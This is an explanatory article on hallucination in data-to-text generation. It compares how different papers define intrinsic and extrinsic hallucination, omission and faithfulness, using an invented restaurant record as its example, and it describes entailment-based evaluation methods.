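# Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in data-to-text generation, and what they mean when a model is asked to fabricate

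## Turning data into text, and what faithful means

Data-to-text generation is the task of turning structured data into prose. For example, a system might turn a table of match statistics into a match report, a weather service's readings into a forecast, or facts from a database into a product description. The task is part of natural language generation, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with producing text, and is decades older than the language models that now generate much of this text. Because the text is meant to convey the data, people judge it largely by whether it does so correctly. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for content that the data contradict or do not support.

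### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest input is a short list of attributes with their values. *The E2E NLG Shared Task* (2017) introduced a widely used collection of such lists about places to eat and drink, each with descriptions by human writers. One record gives the name as Loch Fyne, the type as restaurant, the food as French, the price as under £20 and family-friendly as "yes". The human descriptions follow this record loosely. For example, one writer turned "French" into "wine and cheese", which the record does not contain.

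A similar record, for an invented restaurant, looks like this:

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| name | Aromi |
| type | restaurant |
| food | Italian |
| price | low |
| customer rating | (empty) |

The copy of the E2E collection on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, also includes an Aromi, a Chinese restaurant on the riverside. The Italian Aromi has the same type, food and price as an example in van Deemter (2024), *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, where the restaurant is called "x".

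A faithful sentence about this record would be "Aromi is an Italian restaurant with low prices", since each part comes from a field. The sentence leaves out customer ratings because that field is empty, and an empty field is not evidence of good or poor ratings. It does not really support "nobody has rated Aromi yet" either, since whoever filled in the record may not have had the figure.

Larger databases often store facts as triples. In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) explain that a triple combines a property with its source and its target. One line of the Aromi record would become the triple "Aromi, food, Italian". Many triples linked together make a knowledge graph. The same triples can be written in several file formats. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training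 Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) write the same two facts about an airport in Abilene, Texas, as rows of comma-separated values, as nested JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data) and as a plain list in Markdown.

Realistic inputs are much longer than a restaurant record. In the test data that Song and colleagues use, an ice hockey game is about 335 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a weather forecast about 3,300. The systems must turn these into a game summary and a forecast, and also write phone descriptions from specifications and captions from chart data. Tables are the most common input in research. Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, examined 90 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found that 40 used tables as input.

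### Rules, trained models and prompts

For a long time people wrote the rules by hand. Axelsson and Skantze cite a 1983 system for stock market reports and a 1994 system for weather forecasts. Osuji and colleagues describe the classic design as a chain of steps. For Aromi, the program first picks the fields to mention and drops the empty rating. It then orders the remaining fields and groups food and price into one sentence. Next it picks words, such as "low prices" for the value "low", chooses between "Aromi" and "it", and assembles a grammatical sentence. Simpler systems skip most of these steps and fill the gaps in a ready-made sentence. The lecture slides *Data-to-text NLG with PLMs* show a template with gaps for a name, a type and an area, which yields "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area."

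Osuji and colleagues credit template systems with "built-in faithfulness" to the input. This is mostly true, but the faithfulness applies to the gaps filled from the data and not necessarily to the fixed words around them. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) built a template system for basketball reports for comparison. It writes a sentence about the result and one about each of the six top scorers, all from the table. It always ends with the same line, in which one team plays its next game at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other travels to the Bulls, regardless of the actual schedule.

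The second approach replaces hand-written rules with training. Developers collect many pairs of data and human-written text, and a neural network learns to predict each next word from the data and the words so far, with no separately programmed step for choosing content. Wiseman and colleagues compared several such networks with their template system. A program extracted statements from each report, such as a team and its points, and looked them up in the table. It found that 99.3% of the template system's statements matched the table, compared with 71.8% for the best neural model.

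The measure is imperfect. Reports by professional writers scored only about 92% on a separate portion of the data. Some of that shortfall presumably comes from errors by the extraction program, but human reporters make mistakes too. *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) examines their mistakes alongside those of neural systems. Still, the gap between the template system's 99% and the neural model's 72% is too wide to be explained by flaws in the measure. The neural model's reports were wrong far more often, yet they sounded more like a sports journalist's and scored higher on BLEU, a standard score for word overlap with a human-written text (14.5, against 6.8 for the template system).

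The training pairs are part of the problem. If the human-written text for a French restaurant mentions wine and cheese that aren't in the data, a network trained on that pair learns to add details. Ji, Lee and colleagues make the more general point in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) that training on texts that diverge from their data can encourage a model to write unfaithfully.

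With a large language model, no training on the task is necessary. The user pastes the data into a prompt and asks for a text. Axelsson and Skantze gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo a set of triples, one per line, with an instruction to express briefly only what it was given. On METEOR, the word-matching score that decided the ranking of the WebNLG 2020 competition, the model would have come fifth, ahead of many systems whose builders had trained them for the purpose. (Axelsson and Skantze could not rule out that it had seen the competition's data before.)

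Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, prompted three openly available models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, with new data from public sources. The models wrote fluently, but more than 80% of the texts had at least one error of meaning. Because these models are small by current standards and the figure counts any text with even one error, it doesn't show how often today's best models make mistakes. It does help explain why companies were slow to adopt neural systems. According to Balloccu and Kasner (2024), in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Practical LLM-assisted Data-to-Text Generation*, commercial systems traditionally used rules or templates, while neural systems stayed in research because of problems such as hallucination.

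Researchers have since begun to combine prompting and training. Song and colleagues have a large model write texts for new kinds of data, then train a small model on the results. In all five domains they tested, the small model made fewer errors than models of the same size that they had only prompted or had trained on data from other domains.

### Faithful to the data, true of the world

Everything above measures a text against the data, which is separate from whether the text is true. Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as staying consistent and truthful to the source, meaning whatever the text is checked against. In data-to-text generation, the source is the structured data the system receives. Factuality is agreement with the real world. Usage varies, and Ji and colleagues note that some researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", in which case the two words mean the same thing.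 Distinguishing them is more useful because, in practice, a text can have one property without the other.

Suppose that Aromi really is an Italian restaurant, but that it has raised its prices since someone filled in the record and is now expensive. Then all four combinations are possible:

| | True of the real Aromi | False of the real Aromi |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the record** | "Aromi is an Italian restaurant." | "Aromi is a cheap Italian restaurant." |
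| **Unfaithful to the record** | "Aromi is an expensive Italian restaurant." | "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant." |

The sentence that calls Aromi cheap will mislead a customer, but the error is in the database, which someone needs to correct. The model may have called Aromi expensive because its training data included a recent review, or it may have guessed. Either way, the customer is better off with that sentence, but an evaluator who checks faithfulness will still mark it as an error.

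There is a decent case for that verdict, though it can look perverse. Someone running a restaurant guide with only the record to go on cannot tell the lucky correction from the Norwegian blunder. Ji and colleagues make a similar observation about extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts (intrinsic hallucinations contradict it). Extrinsic additions can be true and even helpful, but most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. Van Deemter leaves real-world truth out of the analysis, "for better or worse", and considers only whether output and input match. By that standard a faithful falsehood is a success, as it must be when researchers deliberately give a model false or fictional data.

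### Leaving things out

"Aromi is an Italian restaurant" is faithful and true, but it omits the price. An omission is information in the source that the text should state but leaves out. The lack of a customer rating is not an omission here, because the record doesn't contain one.

Researchers usually count omissions separately from hallucinations, mainly because whether an omission is an error depends on the assignment. If the job is to express the whole record, a missing price is a mistake. But the basketball tables of Wiseman and colleagues hold 628 entries each on average, and the human reports run to about 337 words, so a reporter is expected to leave out most of the table, though not to make anything up. Van Deemter makes the same distinction for summaries, which must follow from their source but need to cover only its most important parts.

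A system can also keep its error count low by writing very little, so researchers who want to know whether it has improved need to measure how much of the data it still covers. When Song and colleagues trained their large model on the E2E restaurant data instead of a broader collection, its error counts were competitive in some of the simpler domains, but it covered substantially less of the input.

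The two faults also differ in seriousness, according to Ehud Reiter, a longtime researcher in the field. His *hallucination in neural nlg* (2018) compares what three neural systems wrote about a coffee shop called Cotto, near The Bakers. One system gave it a low price range, though the record had no price. Another called it a pub. The third wrote only that Cotto was a place near The Bakers. For texts with important medical, financial or engineering information, Reiter considers the first two outputs completely unacceptable and the third "very undesirable". This ranking seems right for coffee shops, but it does not always hold. Van Deemter's counterexample is a weather forecast that fails to mention a hurricane. Listeners will conclude that none is coming, even if every sentence they heard was accurate.

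### Where "hallucination" came from

The term "hallucination" came to text generation from research on images, where it first had an almost positive meaning. Ji and colleagues trace it to computer vision work in which a program "hallucinated" plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a low-resolution picture. Image captioning researchers later used it for objects that appeared in the caption but not in the picture, and text generation still uses it in roughly that sense.

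The term "hallucination" was in use for data-to-text generation by 2017, when Wiseman and colleagues remarked that their model "hallucinates". It had written that a basketball team won "in front of their home crowd", a phrase that is likely in a match report but was wrong in this case and unsupported by the table. In November 2018, Reiter reported that the topic had come up several times at INLG, a conference on language generation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the original notion to a 2019 machine translation paper on translations unrelated to their source text. Wiseman and colleagues used the word earlier, but only in a remark.

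All of these early uses involved a source to check against. As language models came to answer questions without one, many researchers began to use the word for any fluent statement that is false about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate the resulting ambiguity with a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) reports that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

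Data-to-text research has largely kept the older meaning of hallucination and tolerates very little of it. Ji and colleagues contrast this work with open-ended conversation, where a system also has to be engaging and some looseness is acceptable. Their examples of data-to-text work are descriptions of patient records and of tables in scientific reports. Readers of such texts often cannot see the underlying data or could not interpret it, so they are unlikely to catch an invented figure. Even in clinical texts, some errors matter more than others. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, points out that wrongly describing a patient as vomiting in a consultation summary could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not.

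All of this assumes that the user wants the text to match the data. Suppose a user gives a model the Aromi record and asks for a description of an expensive Norwegian restaurant, or for an invented five-star rating to fill the empty field. If the model complies, it will contradict the record or add to it, but "hallucination" may no longer be the right word for that.

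## The two kinds of hallucination, intrinsic and extrinsic

Researchers commonly divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which roughly speaking contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. These definitions are good enough for many purposes, but researchers have used the terms for different distinctions, so the same sentence can count as an intrinsic hallucination in one paper and an extrinsic one in another. To compare published error rates, or to decide whether an invented rating for Aromi is a mistake, readers need to know which distinction the researchers meant.

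### Where the material comes from

An early version of this distinction comes from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They say a summary contains a hallucination if the article does not support some part of it, though paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article are allowed. They then sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations come from "synthesizing content using the information present in the input document", when the model misrepresents terms or concepts from the article. Extrinsic hallucinations are "model generations that ignore the source material altogether".

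One of their articles is about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because Khan and the office of mayor are both in the article, but it doesn't say that Khan had held the office. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" isn't in the article, so it is extrinsic. Giving "2016" as the year of the election is also extrinsic because the year, though correct, isn't in the article.

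Sorting hallucinations by origin is partly a way of guessing at their causes. Maynez and colleagues suspect that a model that processes the article poorly will garble its content, while a model that relies too little on it will generate text as a language model would without the article, bringing in outside material. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. The system with a copying mechanism, which can take words directly from the article, had the smallest share of summaries with extrinsic hallucinations (63.3%) and the largest share with intrinsic ones (19.9%). But the four systems' intrinsic rates ranged only from 16.9% to 19.9%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

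### Contradicted, or merely unsupported

Other researchers soon gave the two terms a logical meaning. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, credits the terms to Maynez and colleagues but defines an intrinsic error as a fact that the source contradicts and an extrinsic error as one on which the source is neutral. Ji and colleagues use this version in their own survey, which Liu and colleagues cite for what became the standard distinction. Under that distinction, an intrinsic hallucination is "generated output that contradicts the source content", and an extrinsic hallucination is output that "can neither be supported nor contradicted by the source".

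Ji and colleagues' example for data-to-text generation is a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. A report that gives the team's record as "18-4" contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the table. The sentence "Houston has won two straight games and six of their last seven" is extrinsic, because the table has no results for recent games. This part of the survey describes extrinsic hallucination slightly differently, as "extra information irrelevant to the input". That can't be quite what they mean, since a winning streak is relevant to a team's record. The example works only if the test is whether the table contains the information.

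Often the two definitions agree, but it is easy to construct a sentence on which they don't. Recall that the record for Aromi gives the price as "low" and leaves the customer rating empty. Now suppose that a model writes:

> Aromi has a low customer rating.

The model wrongly combined the word "low" with the idea of a customer rating, both of which come from the record. This is the same fault as in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", so the sentence is intrinsic when classified by origin. But it is extrinsic under the logical definition, because an empty field does not contradict a low rating.

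The two definitions also differ in the opposite direction. "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the record, at least if a restaurant has only one cuisine, so Ji and colleagues would call it intrinsic. Maynez and colleagues, going by their treatment of "Nigel", would call it extrinsic because "Norwegian" appears nowhere in the record.

The survey by Ji and colleagues doesn't keep its definition of intrinsic hallucination fully apart from that of Maynez and colleagues. In one of its examples, a chatbot is given a passage that lists Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal among the leading tennis players, and it replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. The survey classifies this as intrinsic hallucination, although nothing in the passage rules out a player of that name. The reply fits the criterion of Maynez and colleagues because it scrambles two names from the source.

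For structured data, the logical definition seems better. For example, to classify the "4" in "18-4" by origin, an annotator would have to decide whether the model took the number from the table. A basketball table has hundreds of entries, so almost any small number will appear somewhere in it, and finding a 4 there is weak evidence that the model copied it. The logical question is much easier to answer, because the table lists five losses and the text gives four. It also doesn't require a theory of how the model works. Some cases are still hard, such as fields that could have more than one value, and van Deemter's logical categories are an attempt to handle these more precisely.

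Another option is not to sort hallucinations. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) repeat the definitions of Maynez and colleagues but note that the two kinds are not mutually exclusive. They label each word only as faithful or hallucinated. This loses some information but avoids the risk that annotators agree a word is wrong and disagree about why.

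### Inaccuracy and addition

Data-to-text researchers also still sort hallucinations by origin. In *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?*, Yin and Wan (2022) had human annotators check 1,600 texts, written by five neural models from four datasets, for eight types of error. An "inaccuracy intrinsic" error distorts terms or concepts that appear in the data. In their example, the data give Round Rock as the largest city in Williamson County, Texas, and Georgetown as the county seat, but a model writes that Georgetown is the largest city. An "inaccuracy extrinsic" error is "content which does not exist in the source data".

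They also have a category called "addition", which covers "unnecessary and irrelevant fragments from the source data". The data support these fragments, but the text did not need to include them. If someone asks only what food Aromi serves, a remark about its low prices is an addition. Addition is therefore the opposite of omission, and it is not a kind of hallucination because nothing is invented.

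A further category covers texts that turn a negative statement positive or the reverse. If a record has "no" under family-friendly and the text describes the venue as welcoming families, the error belongs here, whereas Ji and colleagues would call it intrinsic. Counts of intrinsic errors under the two schemes therefore don't measure the same thing.

Yin and Wan report that a copying mechanism, which also made a difference in the summarization study, reduced omissions and extrinsic inaccuracies but slightly increased additions. This is plausible, since a model that copies freely from the data will invent less but will sometimes copy unwanted details.

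Yin and Wan adapted their categories from PolyTope, a scheme for annotating news summaries that Huang, Cui and colleagues developed in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020). They call the two sets of definitions very similar, but PolyTope defines an extrinsic inaccuracy as "content not presented in the source and factually incorrect", while Yin and Wan's definition doesn't require the content to be false. A correct detail from outside the data therefore counts as an error in their scheme but not in PolyTope.

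This is one reason to be careful with published counts. Huang and colleagues found 411 intrinsic inaccuracies and only 46 extrinsic ones in ten systems' summaries of 150 articles, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found extrinsic hallucinations to be far more common. The truth condition may explain some of the difference. But the two groups also used different news datasets, and four of Huang's ten systems could only select text from the article, so they had little opportunity to invent anything. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

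### Is a true addition an error?

In the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used, the human-written "summary" is the journalist's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. By the researchers' definition, 73.1% of these sentences contained extrinsic hallucinations, a higher share than for any of the four models (63.3% to 71.5%). The researchers presumed that the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them. Extrinsic hallucination therefore included both journalists' background knowledge and models' inventions.

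Maynez and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they are true and improve it. They argue that people naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarize. For instance, a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, as a good summary for a particular audience does of that audience's needs. They acknowledge that the field has no consensus on whether such hallucinations are acceptable.

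Their own results give little practical support to the tolerant view, at least for models of the time. Annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google checked 1,869 summaries that contained hallucinations. Even for the best model, over 90% of the hallucinations were erroneous, and only 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful to the article but true. These figures probably overstate how often an individual addition was false, because one false detail made a whole summary false, and a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. Today's models also know far more than these models from 2020, so more of what they add is presumably correct.

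A hallucination can also be both intrinsic and true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without saying that he holds it. If a journalist writes "President Obama", the phrase is intrinsic because it combines material from the article in a way the article does not support, but it is still true. Under the logical definition, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, so it must be false if the source is accurate.

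Later surveys disagree on whether a true addition counts as an extrinsic hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older meaning, under which an extrinsic hallucination can be accurate. In its example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date is extrinsic because the reference data do not include it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) limits the term to output that nobody can verify from the source or from external knowledge bases, so a correct date that a reader can look up would not count.

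*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) has a similar definition and adds that no evidence supports or contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. Taken literally, this means that an ordinary checkable falsehood can belong to neither kind. Suppose a text says Aromi opened in 1987, but a business register gives the year as 2015. The claim doesn't conflict with the record the model received, so it isn't intrinsic, but the register contradicts it, so it isn't extrinsic either.

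For data-to-text generation, the strict rule looks like the right default. The tolerant rule only works if someone can check the facts, which is possible for BBC news but usually not for a patient's record or a company's internal sales figures. Maynez and colleagues had annotators first mark what the article did not support and only then judge what was true. Separating these steps helps here too, because an annotator can record that a detail is missing from the data without deciding that the writer was wrong to include it.

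Whether an extrinsic addition is wrong depends partly on the task. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) allows that such additions may be acceptable or even necessary in creative writing and conversation, provided that they do not introduce false facts. That condition rules out an invented five-star rating, even when the user asks for one.

### From the source to the training data

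All of these definitions depend on a source. But when someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying a document or table, the input contains almost nothing for the answer to contradict. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, therefore keeps the two terms but redefines them. Several of the same researchers, including Ji, had also written the earlier survey. In this benchmark, an extrinsic hallucination is a generation that is "not consistent with the training data", and an intrinsic hallucination is one that contradicts the input or is not supported by it.

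They aim to separate hallucination from factual error. Judging whether a statement is true requires an authority outside the model, and the facts can change or be disputed. At least in principle, neither problem arises when judging whether the model has departed from what it had access to. For example, a model that names the wrong host for the latest Summer Olympics because its training data predate the Games has made a factual error but, on this view, has not hallucinated.

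To see what this does to data-to-text generation, suppose that Aromi really is by the river and that a restaurant guide in the model's training data mentions it. The model receives the usual record, which has no location, and writes:

> Aromi is by the river.

This is a standard example of extrinsic hallucination in the old sense. In the new sense it is intrinsic, because the training data support it but the input does not. Most of what data-to-text researchers used to call extrinsic is now effectively intrinsic.

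The new definition is also hard to apply. Searching everything a large model has learned from is impractical, so Bang and colleagues use substitutes. One test asks questions generated from Wikipedia pages, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave wrong answers to about 45% of the questions it attempted. Another test asks about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", and the model should decline to answer. This test seems to measure something distinct from factual knowledge. The first is less convincing, because comparing answers with Wikipedia is also how one would test for factual errors.

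A more basic worry is that training data support many false claims. Bang and colleagues accept this, and do not count a controversial statement as a hallucination if the training data contain evidence for it. That may be a reasonable standard for studying how models learn, but it would be a poor one for someone who has to rely on a summary of a medical record.

Other researchers have adopted the new definitions, not always noticing that they differ from the earlier ones. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) attribute the training-data definition to the earlier survey by Ji and colleagues, which defined extrinsic hallucination in relation to the source. They also classify "fabricating details not found in the input source" as intrinsic, although the survey treated this as the standard case of extrinsic hallucination.

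Hajji and colleagues do have a practical reason for their division. In their tests on six openly available models, methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree were good at catching extrinsic hallucinations in the new sense but generally failed on intrinsic ones. Measuring the model's attention to its input worked better for intrinsic hallucinations.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) offers some independent support for a new distinction based on the task, though not for giving it the old names. It compared methods for detecting hallucinations on several tasks. In one dataset, annotators had marked whether each hallucination was baseless or in conflict with the evidence, which is close to the older logical distinction, and the methods ranked very similarly on both kinds. But when the task and dataset changed and the model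 stayed the same, the rankings were almost unrelated (an average correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 would mean identical rankings). The study covers only three small models, but it suggests that for detecting hallucinations, what the model was asked to do matters more than whether it contradicted its source or added to it.

### How much usage still varies

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged hallucinations, including nine on data-to-text generation. Most of the studies compared the text with its input, and only seven used external knowledge. The reviewers could not tell what the annotators had compared the text with in 11 studies. Five studies did not define hallucination. The papers were generally vague about whether a statement must contradict the source to count as a hallucination (intrinsic) or need only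 be unverifiable (extrinsic).

Some of the definitions the reviewers quote would be hard for anyone to apply. One, for a medical setting, counts missing information as hallucination. In another, annotators must mark a text down for a single thing that is "not correct", and "gibberish also gets this".

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured* covers a different set of 91 papers, all with "hallucination" in the title and published at five major machine learning and language conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 21% of them define hallucination as unfaithfulness to a given context. Another 40% count any factual error, 35% count only errors that the model states confidently or plausibly, and 4% count output that contradicts itself. The contrast with the 64 human evaluations probably reflects the choice of papers, since almost half of those evaluations were about summarization, where there is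 always a source to compare the output with.

The paper favors defining hallucination as confident error, so a model that gives a wrong answer but admits to being unsure would not be hallucinating. This distinction is useful for question answering but fits data-to-text generation badly. A restaurant guide should not print "Aromi may have a five-star rating", even though the sentence is suitably hedged.

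*What Hallucinations Have We Measured* also shows how hard these definitions are to classify. It counts HalluLens among the papers that treat any factual error as a hallucination, even though Bang and colleagues insist that a false statement consistent with the training data is not one. None of its four categories covers a definition based on training data. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) would be even harder to classify. It describes extrinsic hallucination as inconsistent with the training data, as neither supported nor refuted by the input, and as involving things that do not exist in reality. The remark about the river meets only the second of these conditions.

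Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers use standard definitions from the literature where possible. They also want papers to specify what annotators compare the text with, whether a statement must contradict it or merely lack support to count as an error, and how many types of error there are. The second recommendation seems more valuable, because people cite the same survey for opposite meanings, and a citation alone then does little to clarify which one they intend.

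The table below applies six of the definitions to four sentences about Aromi. It assumes that Aromi serves only Italian food, that it is by the river and that a guide in the model's training data mentions this location. It also assumes that no customer rating exists, and that 1987 is the wrong year, although no published source gives the right one. "Both" means the sentence fits the wording of both categories.

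| Definition | "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant." | "Aromi has a low customer rating." | "Aromi is by the river." | "Aromi opened in 1987." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, but acceptable if it improves the text | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Both | Intrinsic | Not an error | Extrinsic |
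| Yin and Wan | Both | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Not a hallucination | Extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Both | Intrinsic | Both |

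## Testing what follows from the data

Applying the logical definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination requires determining whether the data support a text, contradict it or do neither. Researchers usually check this using entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Aromi is an Italian restaurant" entails "Aromi is a restaurant", but "Aromi is a restaurant" does not entail that it is Italian.

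### Checking in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020) built an automatic test on this idea in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. It uses a language model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. The model takes only ordinary sentences as input, so a template first turns each fact into one. The Aromi record becomes "Aromi is a restaurant. Aromi serves Italian food. Aromi has low prices."

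The test then runs in two directions. To look for hallucinations, it uses all the facts together as the premise and the text as the hypothesis. If the facts don't entail the text, the text contains a hallucination. To look for omissions, it uses the text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. Any fact the text doesn't entail is an omission. "Aromi is an Italian restaurant" passes the hallucination check and fails the omission check only on price, so the test identifies the missing fact. The hallucination check doesn't show which words are unsupported, because it checks the text as a whole.

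The omission check assumes that the text should express every fact. For tasks like writing basketball reports, where the text should include only some of the facts, Dušek and Kasner suggest dropping the check or running it only on the facts the system selected.

Their worked example is a pub called Blue Spice in the riverside area. For the text "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", the test correctly finds an omission (that Blue Spice is a pub) and a hallucination (the children). But the model assigned a 72% probability that the facts contradict the text, and only 17% that they are neutral. Neither fact rules out children, so the claim is extrinsic by the definitions of Ji and colleagues. This doesn't affect the test, which only checks whether entailment is the most probable answer, but it would matter to anyone who used the same model to separate intrinsic from extrinsic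 hallucinations.

The test did well for its time. On 13,230 machine-written restaurant descriptions from the E2E challenge, its results matched those of a hand-written checking program 93.3% of the time on whether a text had any error. Agreement was 91.1% when the test also had to classify the error as a hallucination, an omission or both. On 2,230 texts from WebNLG, a more demanding collection of triples, its results matched human ratings somewhat more than 75% of the time.

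But the ratings and the checking program were unreliable too. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each collection and sided with their test in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG ones. Human raters had, for instance, marked down accurate sentences for being clumsy. Some of the test's mistakes came from bad templates, which produced premises such as "René Goscinny was French people". The test was also less accurate on texts by people, who vary their wording more, with 70% accuracy on 200 human-written descriptions against 97.8% on 400 texts from variants of a single system. A current language model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would still need a rule for what counts as following from the data.

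### Five relations between data and text

This test gives the same result for "Aromi is a vegetarian restaurant" and "Aromi is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", because both fail in both directions. Van Deemter therefore also asks whether the data contradict the text, which gives five categories. The table below applies them to Aromi's type, food and price, taking "affordable" to mean low-priced. The last column uses van Deemter's second example, in which the data show only that the temperature is above 22 degrees Celsius.

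| Category | Do the data entail the text? | Does the text entail the data? | Aromi | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | "Aromi is an affordable Italian restaurant." | "above 22" |
| Too weak | Yes | No | "Aromi is an Italian restaurant." | "above 21" |
| Too strong | No | Yes | "Aromi is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant." | "above 23" |
| Independent | No | No | "Aromi is a vegetarian restaurant." | "below 25" |
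| Contradictory | No, they entail that it is false | No | "Aromi is an affordable Norwegian restaurant." | "below 22" |

Each statement about temperature corresponds to a range. "Above 21" includes every temperature that the data allow and a few that they don't, so it must be true but is less precise than the data. "Above 23" covers only part of the data's range, and would be false at 22.5 degrees, which the data allow. "Below 25" overlaps with the data. Both are true at 24 degrees, but the text is false at 30 and the data are false at 10. "Below 22" doesn't overlap with the data at all.

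Tautologies and self-contradictions need separate treatment. Every record entails "Aromi is Italian or it isn't", so this text is too weak, but it would get a perfect score on a metric that counted only hallucinations. Van Deemter's example of a self-contradiction is a "veggie steak restaurant" (although a place that serves mushroom steaks might fit the description). In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so this text is too strong. It also technically omits nothing, even though it mentions neither Italian food nor the price. That result doesn't help evaluate a restaurant description, so it makes sense that van Deemter puts such texts in a subcategory of their own.

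The intrinsic/extrinsic distinction is coarser than this scheme. Intrinsic hallucination matches the contradictory category, but extrinsic hallucination includes both "too strong" and "independent". The two vegetarian sentences in the table are therefore both extrinsic, although one conveys the whole record and the other leaves out the food and the price. A text that is too weak gets no label, because the distinction doesn't cover omissions.

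How much these distinctions matter depends on the task. Separating independent texts from contradictory ones is useful because an editor can correct "Norwegian" from the record but has to look elsewhere to find out whether Aromi is vegetarian. An "independent" text differs from a "too strong" one only in that it also omits some of the data. A basketball report always omits something, so it can never be well matched or too strong. That leaves three categories, which correspond to the familiar faithful, extrinsic and intrinsic. Van Deemter accepts that the full scheme applies only when the text has to express all of its input.

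The scheme also doesn't measure how much is wrong. "Aromi is a Norwegian restaurant" gets the same label as "Aromi is an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although it also leaves out the price. The scheme doesn't take a text's topic into account either. Given the Aromi record, "The cat is on the mat" is labelled independent, just like "Aromi is a vegetarian restaurant". Van Deemter considers these limitations acceptable as long as people know about them. The first seems more serious for long texts, because a report with one wrong number would get the same label as a report with fifty. Judging each sentence separately would help, but then almost every accurate sentence would be labelled too weak.

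### What a record rules out

"Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant has a single cuisine, and the triple "Aromi, food, Italian" doesn't guarantee that. Database researchers have long studied this problem. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, describe two opposite ways to treat a statement missing from a database. The closed-world assumption is that the statement is false, while the open-world assumption is that it might be true. Suppose a database lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and someone asks whether she was a citizen of Australia. The answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption.

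The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of its own employees, while the open-world assumption suits large databases compiled from the web, which are never complete. But either assumption, applied consistently, would remove the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. All hallucinations would be intrinsic under the closed-world assumption, because the record would contradict every fact that a writer adds, and extrinsic under the open-world assumption, because a record that lists only positive facts can't contradict anything.

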